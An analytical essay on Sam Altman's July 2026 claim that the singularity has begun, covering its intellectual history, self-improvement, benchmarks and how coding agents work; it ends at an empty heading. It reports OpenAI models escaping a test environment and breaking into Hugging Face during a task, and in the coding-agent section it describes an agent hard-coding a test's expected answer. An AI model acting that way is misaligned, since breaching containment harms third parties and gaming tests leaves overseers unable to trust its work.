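# Sam Altman's July 2026 claim that the singularity has begun: coding agents, computing power and AI's part in building AI

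## What "singularity" and "self-improvement" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people design still better machines, so that people can no longer predict how progress will unfold. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and for decades it was discussed mostly by mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on a podcast that we are now in the singularity.

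Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which AI improves AI, and each gain makes the next easier or faster. In full RSI, an AI designs its successor without human help. People often use "RSI" and "singularity" interchangeably, although writers have used "singularity" to mean several different things. Evidence for a singularity in one sense may not be evidence for it in another.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

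Most later discussion descends from three sentences by the statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could design something better than itself.
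4. The same goes for the machine it designs, and for the one after that.

Good did not explicitly say that the machine could design machines better than itself, but his argument needs this assumption. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

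The definition is stricter than the argument needs, because for the chain to start, a machine only has to be better than people at designing machines, not at poetry or law. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) had started from the narrower idea that once a machine is "good enough", people can use it to design a better one. This is why the present argument is mostly about AI research rather than whether a chatbot can do everything a person can.

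But the four steps don't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making brains was easier. Good guessed in reply that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. If the true figure were a hundred times the cost, and a hundred times more for the next step, the logic would still hold but the explosion would never happen. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, later described the missing condition by analogy with nuclear fission: each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

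Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, called this runaway the "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It would happen because greater-than-human intelligence, once created, would create still more intelligent entities even faster. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

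Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could involve people as well as machines. Besides intelligent computers, he listed large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvements to the human brain. But he considered superhuman intelligence of some kind essential to the singularity, and wrote that without it we would get only "a glut of technical riches". The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge drew a slight distinction between that remark and his own idea, because von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge also thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already, in 1993, get top marks on any written intelligence test, but he did not conclude that the singularity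 had arrived.

He also described how the singularity might never happen. If people never managed to automate the design work needed to keep improving hardware, its performance would level off. We would have very powerful machines and awesome commercial products, but the intellectual runaway would never start. He wrote that this would probably seem like a golden age to the people living in it.

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and so deeply, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He illustrated how exponential growth can take people by surprise with the example of a lake whose lily pads double every few days. For months they cover less than one per cent of the water. Then, while the owner is on holiday, seven more doublings multiply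 the pads 128-fold and they cover the whole lake.

In mathematics, *y* = 1/*x* has a singularity at *x* = 0, because *y* passes every finite limit as *x* shrinks towards zero. The exponential growth Kurzweil described stays finite at every date, however steep it becomes. He accepted that it involves "no discontinuity, no rupture", and only looks like a rupture to people who have not been enhanced to keep up with it. In 2005 he wrote that "we are now in the early stages of this transition", near the "knee of the curve".

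The knee is the weak part of this definition, because an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere and where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph. The bend appears in the last two or three years on a graph of the last decade, but in the last few decades on a graph of the last century. So if the singularity is defined by steepness alone, a person can claim at almost any date that it has begun, and no measurement can settle whether they are right.

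Kurzweil too expected machine intelligence to improve its own design in a faster and faster cycle, so his argument did not rest on steepness alone. The chapter ends with an imagined conversation in which one character observes that people already use machines to design machines. Another, Charles Darwin, replies that in 2004 human designers still guide the machines, and that once machines operate at human level, "it kind of closes the loop".

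All three men expected machines eventually to take over the improvement of machines, but they differed on what makes this a singularity. For Good it is the loop of machines repeatedly improving machines, for Vinge the arrival of minds we cannot predict, and for Kurzweil the speed of change, with humans merging into the technology as it accelerates. Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong forms of these ideas contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's smooth curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 is predicting the behaviour of minds that Vinge held to be unpredictable. They are also assuming that research keeps its old pace, when an intelligence explosion would speed it up.

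For Good and Vinge, a singularity requires more than fast exponential growth. If human engineers doubled the world's computing power every year for decades without AI's help, there would be no singularity in this older sense. Revenue, chip counts and test scores could rise with or without the loop, so evidence for it has to show that AI causes some of the rise and that better AI causes more of it. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reported in November that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on whether this loop, recursive self-improvement (RSI), is near.

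### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn an input into an output. *Training* means adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. *Inference* means running the model without changing the weights, which happens whenever someone types a question into ChatGPT.

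The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes development as a multi-stage process that needs large datasets, specialised skill and a great deal of *compute*, meaning computing power. Starting from scratch, a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In outline the stages look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Where code comes in | Where compute comes in |
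|---|---|---|---|
| First training | The model predicts the next piece of text, over and over, across an enormous collection; software corrects the weights after its errors | Programs that gather and filter the data and spread the work over thousands of chips | Many small experiments, then one long run on a great many chips |
| Post-training | Further training gives the model particular skills and behaviour, often by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts | Practice tasks, and the programs that grade them | More training, plus inference to produce the attempts |
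| Evaluation | Staff test what the model can do and whether it is safe to release | Test environments and scoring programs | Inference, repeated over many tasks |
| Running it for users | The model answers requests or works as an agent | The service itself, and the tools the model can call on | Inference, which grows with the number of users and the length of each job |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in AI capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data in the initial training. Models give better answers in mathematics, software and science when they have more compute to work through intermediate steps before answering. Developers can therefore use inference to make a system more capable as well as to serve customers, and both uses require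 the same kinds of chip that research needs.

Every row of the table involves code, so an AI that writes good code could be useful to its makers almost everywhere, but it would not necessarily speed up the whole process by the same amount. A program written in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for chips, and the training run it starts may still take weeks. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three possible feedback loops, in which AI might improve AI software, chip technology or chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest delays, since each cycle needs only a newly trained model, while each cycle of the chip-production loop needs new factories. Whether the software loop could keep accelerating by itself, with the stock of chips held fixed,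 is disputed.

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, written for the University of Sydney, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) stress that a released model's weights do not change while it runs. Making a smarter model takes another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialist chips and enormous amounts of energy. They are right, so "self-improvement" cannot at present mean a program rewriting its own mind overnight, as is popularly imagined. This does not affect Good's argument, which only requires a machine to design a better machine, even if its own weights are fixed. Riemer and Peter also make an observation more relevant to the loop, that AI already generates training data, tunes prompts and writes the code around models, but always inside a training or engineering process that people started.

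### From tool to designer

AI can carry out more or less of that process, and it is useful to distinguish four degrees. A single research project, testing whether a new way of filtering the training data gives a better model, can illustrate them.

At the lowest degree, the AI is a tool that saves time. A researcher designs the experiment, writes most of the code, and uses the AI to finish lines or explain an error message. The idea of working this way is old. Good recalled that in 1946 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman suggested a colleague might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working closely together until an ultraintelligent machine existed.

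An assistant goes further and completes assigned tasks. The researcher asks it to train three small models on the filtered data and three on the unfiltered data, compare them and report back. It may work for hours without supervision. The researcher still chooses the question and decides whether to believe the answer.

An AI acting as a researcher would choose and run its own projects. It would decide that data filtering was worth studying, design the comparison, notice odd results, decide whether to pursue the idea, and choose how to use its compute budget. People might set the broad aim and read the conclusions. At the last degree, full RSI, the system designs its successor unaided, from the first idea to the finished model. Good was describing this when he wrote that "later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines".

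The biggest step is probably from assistant to researcher, because the AI then takes over from people in judging what to do next. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses the company's Gemini models to search for better algorithms, has found some that Google uses in training Gemini. In one sense that is AI improving AI, but AlphaEvolve is still an assistant, because engineers choose the problem and write the program that scores the candidate solutions. Faisal Hoque cites it in a *Fast Company* article on Altman's claim. His *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* makes much the same distinction, arguing that people supply the goals, grant the compute, judge the results and authorise the changes, and that the improvement would stop if they left.

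Feedback can begin at the lower degrees of self-improvement, where people are still part of the loop. Even a tool that only saves time may bring the next model forward, and that model may be a better tool. Altman called AI-assisted research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" on similar grounds in an earlier essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. The strength of the feedback depends on how much of the work the AI speeds up and how much the people and chips can handle, so the lower degrees leave open whether progress accelerates or is only a little faster than it would have been.

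### Benchmarks and time horizons

Researchers mostly use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers, to measure what models can do. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release overstate how useful a system turns out to be, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

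A benchmark percentage also gives little idea of how big a job a model can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, devised the *time horizon* to measure this. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task, around 1,000 runs in all, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

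A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

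The horizon measures task length by how long people take, though newspapers and companies often read it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from outsiders with little background, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need far less. In January 2026 one of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complained that readers overstate the precision of the figures, though horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. By May METR had added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is least reliable for the most capable models.

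METR's results are also limited as evidence about self-improvement. Its tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have a result that a program can check. A longer horizon therefore means that a person can hand a larger job to an assistant. The tasks don't test the ability to choose which job is worth doing, which is what separates a researcher from an assistant.

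## What Altman said in July 2026

Altman made the claim on Relentless, a podcast where Ti Morse (2026) mostly interviews company founders. The episode, *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup*, came out on 25 July and lasts just under 70 minutes. Most of it is practical advice about choosing an idea, hiring executives and staying calm when things go wrong. The singularity comes up about a quarter of the way through.

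### The interview

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman told Morse. "This is the moment." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the remarks for *Fortune* in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

Morse had apparently asked Altman what motivates him. The longest published version of the answer is a Chinese translation in 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*. It opens with Altman saying he is most motivated by doing the most interesting and important work he can imagine, and that ten years ago this was at best a distant dream. The next part appears in English in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Altman said that we are now "in the moment that we used to talk about at the lunch table", though nobody had been very serious about it then. He said he had been waiting for it his whole life and expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive,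 awesome for the world".

He also qualified the claim, saying "Any one moment is not the tipping point." 新智元 gives a fuller version, in which he said that everything is growing exponentially at a crazy rate, so no single moment feels like the tipping point. But he thought this was another decisive period, like OpenAI's first days, in which the curve could go one way or the other. This is hard to reconcile with "This is the moment", unless "moment" means a period of some years.

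The episode also covers OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and its shortage of compute, but much later. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, a Turkish report, puts the start of the singularity passage at about 16:46. Podcast Alpha (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute*, a newsletter about podcasts, gives times for four other passages:

| Time | Subject | What Altman said |
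|---|---|---|
| 16:46 | The singularity | It has begun |
| 18:14 | "AI authoritarianism" | OpenAI exists to prevent centralised control of AI |
| 48:13 | Compute | OpenAI "badly undershot", because he "got psyched out by the financial markets" |
| 52:02 | Codex | It started far behind Anthropic's Claude Code, and most of the best programmers he knows now use it |
| 55:33 | Sora, OpenAI's video app | It "would have been super successful", but OpenAI closed it to free compute for coding |

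Altman did not offer coding agents or compute as reasons for saying that the singularity has begun; readers have to infer that connection from the interview as a whole. Within a minute and a half of making the claim, he was talking about who should control AI, and he called some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying". The passages on compute, Codex and Sora come half an hour later and are about how OpenAI was managed. It bought too few chips, fell behind in coding, and gave up a promising product to catch up.

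Reporters did connect them, each with a different argument. Küstür wrote that progress in coding, research and problem-solving underlies Altman's view. The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity* cited as proof how quickly AI companies now release models. ABC News reported that Altman claims AI has reached a threshold at which it "can improve itself". This is the reporter's explanation of "singularity", and the article does not quote Altman saying it. 新智元 lists a two- to threefold rise in scientists' productivity among the points Altman added in July, but the claim comes from his 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. There he wrote that he was hearing it from scientists, and he cited no study.

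Altman's evidence of rapid change was mostly about startups. 闻乐 and 文婷 (2026), in *奥特曼也逃不过刷TikTok上瘾，Sora背后最抓马的一段来了*, published an edited Chinese transcript for the technology site QbitAI. They polished it with AI, so it is a better guide to what he talked about than to his exact words. Altman describes a two-week-old company that had rebuilt documents, slides and spreadsheets around AI, which he thought would have taken at least a year a decade ago. He also says that people, companies and AI models all grow exponentially, and that the market still hasn't accepted this about the models. These claims are about what people can do with AI, and the startup's impressive product is little evidence of how OpenAI makes its next model.

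The passages on Codex and compute are more relevant to that, even though Altman did not use them as evidence. A good coding agent could speed up much of the work on a new model. But when Morse asked whether chips, energy or data centres were the biggest bottleneck, Altman put chips first and energy second. A company short of both can't run every experiment its agents can write. People were also still deciding how to use the chips. They chose to close Sora, which Podcast Alpha compares to their decision to drop robotics after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

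According to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), another Chinese account of the interview, Altman said that the industry was entering a third stage, after chatbots and coding agents.

### The essays of 2017 and 2025

Altman had announced something similar twice before. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he discussed when humans and machines would merge, which most people in Silicon Valley put between 2025 and 2075. He wrote that people used to call this the singularity, and had perhaps stopped because the word "implies a single moment in time". He expected a gradual process and warned that "gradual processes are hard to notice". He believed the merge had already started a few years earlier.

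His evidence in 2017 was that phones tell us what to do, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines decide what we think. This is odd given his recollection in July that the singularity had been a distant dream ten years earlier. The two are compatible only if the merge he said had started by 2017 was much weaker than the singularity he and his colleagues discussed at lunch. Hudson (2017) made this point in a December 2017 blog post, writing that the traditional singularity is about machines improving too fast for prediction, while Altman was describing a change in human beings. Hudson was also fairly sure that the merge had not started.

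In *The Merge*, Altman described a feedback loop in which we build more computing power, run AI on it, and "it figures out how to build even better chips". But he gave a different reason for expecting the merge sooner than most people did. He wrote that hardware and the number of smart people working on AI were both growing exponentially, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast".

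The mathematics doesn't quite work, because multiplying two exponentials only gives a steeper exponential. If computing power doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, their product grows about 2.8-fold every year. In a true double exponential, such as 2 raised to the power 2^*t*, the growth rate keeps rising, and the values run 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. An intelligence explosion would look more like a double exponential. More chips and researchers do not produce that by themselves, though AI that designs better chips might.

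By June 2025 Altman was more definite. *The Gentle Singularity* begins: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. "Takeoff" is a specialist term for the moment when AI begins to improve itself (Fortune, 2025). People who use the term disagree about whether takeoff would be slow or fast, and *Fortune* took the title to mean that Altman expected a fairly slow one.

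He described several loops in the essay:

- **Research.** Existing tools help people to find scientific insights and to build better AI. This is the loop he called "larval", and he distinguished it from an AI "completely autonomously updating its own code".
- **Infrastructure.** AI creates economic value, which attracts money for more data centres, which run more powerful AI, which creates more value. He called this a "flywheel of compounding infrastructure buildout".
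- **Robots.** People make the first million humanoid robots in the old-fashioned way. Those robots then dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centres.

Only the research loop involved AI helping to design AI. The infrastructure loop could run just as fast if humans came up with every idea, as long as customers kept paying. The robot loop was a conditional forecast. So was Altman's most dramatic remark about research, that if AI lets us do a decade's work in a year, or a month, then progress will obviously be quite different.

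In the essay, Altman made one prediction that people could soon check, that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". It came true in May 2026, before the podcast, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a mathematical problem about 80 years old. Altman deserves some credit for seeing where the technology was going, but his prediction was about what models can do and doesn't show what causes them to improve.

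Altman again described the singularity as gradual. It "happens bit by bit," he wrote, and the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Because the curve always looks this way, its shape can't be used to show that a takeoff has started, which is also the problem with Kurzweil's "knee of the curve". Altman also thought that people quickly get used to each new wonder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that we are "used to" AI only in the sense that we take a few easy gains and find ways to ignore the rest. If he is right, the public's calm is evidence of how busy people are, and the underlying change may be less gentle than it feels.

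### The gradual and self-improvement readings

On the *gradual reading* of the July remark, people, AI, money, chips and power stations reinforce one another on a long exponential curve with no single turning point, so we are "in" the singularity the way Britain in 1800 was in the industrial revolution. On the *self-improvement reading*, AI models are already a significant cause of better AI models.

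Altman's words mostly favour the gradual reading. He said in July that no one moment is the tipping point, and he had been describing a gradual process since 2017. But the self-improvement reading also has some basis in what he said. He had already called AI-assisted research an early form of recursive self-improvement, and in the July interview he talked about intelligence producing more intelligence, which is much closer to Good's loop than anything he said about startups. He also chose the word "singularity", though "boom" or "revolution" would have suited the gradual reading.

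The gradual and self-improvement readings can both be true, since "one smooth curve" can still bend upwards because AI is speeding up research. They differ over what causes the progress. If AI turned out to contribute almost nothing to AI research, the self-improvement reading would be false, but the gradual reading would still hold as long as money and chips remained available.

This makes the gradual reading harder to refute but less informative. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, each new capability can count as another sign that it has arrived. It is hard to say what, other than a long stall in progress, would count as a sign that it hasn't. The self-improvement reading can be tested by measuring how much of the research AI does and whether that speeds the research up.

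In comments to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Brian Jackson of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group proposed a different test. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Jackson thought that losing control of an AI would be part of a singularity, but that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". He is right about the incident, since the models were trying to complete a task people had given them. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require independent goals, because an AI that designed a better AI every time someone asked would satisfy Good's argument.

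### Has Altman changed the meaning of the word?

Matteo Wong objected in *The Atlantic* that Altman has changed what "singularity" means. If so, Altman can be right in his own sense of the word while most listeners think he is claiming something much stronger.

Riemer and Peter make a similar objection based on Vinge's definition. They read it as requiring that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself, and they argue that the systems OpenAI sells do neither. Their claim that the term "singularity" has a precise meaning is too strong, since Vinge and Kurzweil already meant different things by it.

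The best reply to Wong is that, given the same disagreement, there was no single meaning for Altman to change. Altman explained publicly in 2017 why he disliked the suggestion of a single moment, and he put "gentle" in the title of his 2025 essay, so he did not loosen the definition in July 2026 after the facts failed to meet a stricter one. Slow takeoff was also a recognised position in the debate long before then.

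I think this reply works for the essays but fails for the podcast, where Altman said that we are now in the very moment he and his colleagues used to talk about at lunch. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they talked about superintelligent AI, which they did not expect to see in their lifetimes. If the singularity is a long curve that was already a few years along in 2017, they were living in it during those lunches. The excitement in Altman's remark comes from the older meaning of the word. He may use it for a gradual process, but he can't also claim that this is the event he used to joke about unless he shows that something close to superintelligence or self-improvement has arrived, which he didn't try to do in July.

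Someone might reply that the older meaning doesn't matter much. Smith increasingly doubts that an intelligence explosion is what people worried about AI safety should be discussing. AI could transform an economy, or do terrible damage, without designing its successor. But this argument is about what deserves our attention, not whether Altman's statement was true.

### Musk and Clark

Two other prominent figures in AI made the same claim in 2026, on different grounds. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with it, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X a few days before the podcast came out. He was replying to a list of recent events, which 新智元 reproduces. The list included the Hugging Face break-in, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (an 87-year-old problem in mathematics), the unit distance result, progress on a Paul Erdős problem about primitive sets, and many previously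 unknown software flaws that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found.

The list is impressive, and most of it would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. But every item is something AI did in the outside world rather than a case of AI improving AI. The items are therefore better evidence for Vinge's criterion, greater-than-human intelligence, than for Good's, and they support Vinge's only within mathematics and computer security. Musk did not explain in his post which criterion he had in mind.

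Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a much fuller argument on 17 October, when he delivered the Per Jacobsson lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He published the text two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as a future in which AI drastically increases the pace of scientific and technical progress, so that people struggle to keep up, and said that this year "we have gained convincing evidence that it has now begun".

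Some of Clark's evidence overlaps with Musk's. He cited AI's part in solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several Erdős problems, and said that in many cases the AI had supplied the core insight. He also cited viruses that researchers had designed with AI, largely AI-designed drugs that are in trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He stressed that the same underlying technology was behind all of these uses, and the same frontier model was behind most of them.

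Unlike Musk and Altman in July, Clark also gave AI's role in its own development as a reason. He said he had spent years trying to convince people that AI systems might one day "gain the ability to build themselves", and that the moment had arrived. He then made the more modest claim that AI "is contributing to its own development". As evidence, he said Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. This puts AI somewhere between an assistant and a researcher, well short of building itself. Code is only an input to research, so ten times as much of it could speed up research by anything from a little to a great deal.

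Another gap in Clark's argument is that he defined the singularity by the speed of progress, but most of his evidence is about what AI can do. He placed the general acceleration in the future, saying "we should expect" the pace of science to speed up in the coming years. By his own account, research productivity has been falling for half a century while the number of researchers has grown, so AI has to make up for that decline before science as a whole speeds up. His examples are good reasons to expect an acceleration, but they don't show that it has already happened. This may be why he refers to "the early stages of the singularity" in his introduction to the published text.

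Both Clark and Altman run companies that profit when people believe AI is about to transform the world. Clark at least raised the problem himself, describing himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people making it happen.

### What Altman has said since

A month after the podcast, Altman sounded much more cautious about the pace of change. On 24 August he appeared on David Senra's show, which 字母榜's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026) summarises in Chinese. Senra asked him about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, the founder of Shopify, that every business would be up for grabs again in 2026. Altman admires Lütke but disagreed about the timing. He said that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected it to transform the software industry immediately, but it didn't. He said the economy has enormous inertia because people keep buying from the same companies and using the same tools. He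 thought this was good because it makes the transition smoother, but it meant that everyone, including him, had been too optimistic about timing.

Altman used himself as an example. He has Codex, which he regards as close to magic, but he still copies and pastes by hand and deals with email the way he has for 20 years. He blamed the product, saying it was not yet good enough to make him change.

None of this directly contradicts the July claim. On the self-improvement reading, the claim is about what happens inside OpenAI, where AI research could be speeding up with little effect on the rest of the economy. But it weakens the argument from startups, because a few very fast young companies may not be representative of the economy as a whole. Altman's admission about 2023 is also a reason to be careful with his announcements about timing, since he was right about the technology then but wrong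 about how soon it would matter.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported that month in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

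A limit of this kind assumes that AI can be smarter than people by some amount. Two days later, Brock (2026) attacked that assumption in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, saying that Altman had stated it as plainly as anyone. Brock quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as something measurable, is only "what the tests test". The objection has some force against using perplexity as the measure, since a model could predict text far better than any person and still be poor at choosing a research project. But regulators limit many things using imperfect proxies, and a rough limit could still be useful if the proxy rises with the danger.

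Altman defended the idea of limits in a conversation with Ben Horowitz and Erik Torenberg on the a16z podcast, released on 6 December. Although he had said in July that the singularity had begun, he said on the podcast that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

The word "eve" makes little sense on the gradual reading, which has no threshold for us to be on the eve of, though it would be unfair to make too much of one phrase in a long conversation. It makes good sense if the singularity is full RSI, which Altman talked about as something that hasn't happened yet. He said he was not very confident that "we push the button on full RSI and nothing goes wrong", so there would have to be limits on how fast and how far it could go. This remark is the clearest evidence that even Altman doesn't believe the strongest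 version of the self-improvement reading. It is still compatible with the weaker version, in which AI speeds up research that people still direct.

Altman wanted limits so that AI would stay close enough to human intelligence that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Vinge's singularity is the point at which people can no longer do this. In effect, Altman was asking governments to prevent or at least postpone Vinge's singularity, less than five months after he had welcomed its arrival.

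His priorities had shifted too. According to 闻乐 and 文婷's transcript, the AI risk that worried him most in July was that a few people would monopolise the technology, and his remedy was to make it cheap, excellent and available to everyone. In December he said that limits on full RSI seemed more important to him than a rule giving everybody access to new models before AI companies use them for automated research. He told Horowitz and Torenberg that this was a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist" to accept. But he did not think the limits had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter as well, much as he had hoped in *The Merge*.

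## How coding agents work and how far they had come

Codex and its main rival, Claude Code, are coding agents, which are language models that work on a software task in a loop. They read files, write code, run it, check the result and try again.

### Fixing a failing test

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It can't open a file or run a program, so separate software, called the *harness*, does these things for it. The harness gives the model a list of available actions, carries out the ones specified in the model's output, and adds each result to the model's next input.

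Suppose an online shop has a function that calculates delivery dates, and one of the shop's automated tests fails. (A test is a small program that runs the code on a known case and compares the answer with the expected one.) A developer tells the agent to fix it, and the work might go like this:

1. The model requests a run of the test. The output shows that for an order placed on 28 February 2028 with two-day delivery, the test expects 1 March but the function gives 2 March.
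2. The model searches for the function and reads the file. The code has a list of month lengths in which February always has 28 days, but 2028 is a leap year.
3. The model writes a change that replaces the list with the programming language's own calendar functions.
4. It runs the test again, and the test passes.
5. It runs the shop's other tests. One of them now fails, because the invoicing code used the same list. The model changes that file too and runs everything again.
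6. Every test passes, so the model writes a short description of the changes and stops.

The developer usually receives the result as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that someone has to approve, or "merge", before it becomes part of the program. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which Codex fixed a project's test configuration. The change passed all 14 automated checks, and the project merged it in about a day with no recorded discussion.

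On larger jobs, an agent can divide the work among *subagents*, each of which runs its own loop on one part. If the shop wanted to check every date calculation in its software, one subagent could take the invoices and another the refunds, and neither would have to read through the other's details. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the page that launched its July models, the "ultra" setting runs four agents in parallel by default. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, this raised the score of the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 88.8% to 91.9%. The model failed over a quarter fewer tasks, but the setting uses more tokens, the pieces of text by which OpenAI charges.

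A person can also start several agents on unrelated tasks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes agents that work beside the developer in real time from autonomous ones that take a task and report back when they finish. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an interview with the people who built Codex, recommends running many tasks at once rather than trying to perfect a single request. The developer then has several pull requests to check instead of one.

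### Where the loop goes wrong

An agent can solve the wrong problem. If the shop promises delivery within two *working* days, the test is wrong because it counts calendar days. An agent told to make it pass would do so, and the shop would still give customers the wrong date before every weekend. Nothing in the loop would reveal the mistake, because the person who wrote the test misunderstood the promise.

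Code can also pass a test and still be wrong. The agent could add a line that returns 1 March whenever the order date is 28 February 2028, which would satisfy the test without fixing the leap-year error. This can happen even when the agent doesn't take such a shortcut. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites the case of a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software. The code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist saw that one of the calculations was physically invalid.

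Errors also build up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time, so a small gain in reliability can make a much longer task possible. Real agents do better than this when a failing test exposes the mistake, as in step 5 above, and worse when an early mistake goes unnoticed, such as a badly designed database that they then build everything else on.

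The usual safeguard is a person who understands the code, but using agents may weaken that understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. Each student built a variant of noughts and crosses. Those with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they had to extend the game without the agent, their advantage mostly disappeared. The participants were students using GPT-4.1, an old model, so the result may not carry over to professionals or newer models.

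Some evidence about professional developers is reassuring. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after they began using agents, with 228 others as a control group. Those who adopted agents wrote 77% longer pull-request descriptions and did somewhat more testing. Their reviews became faster and less detailed, but so did the control group's, so agents were probably not the cause.

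### How OpenAI fell behind and caught up

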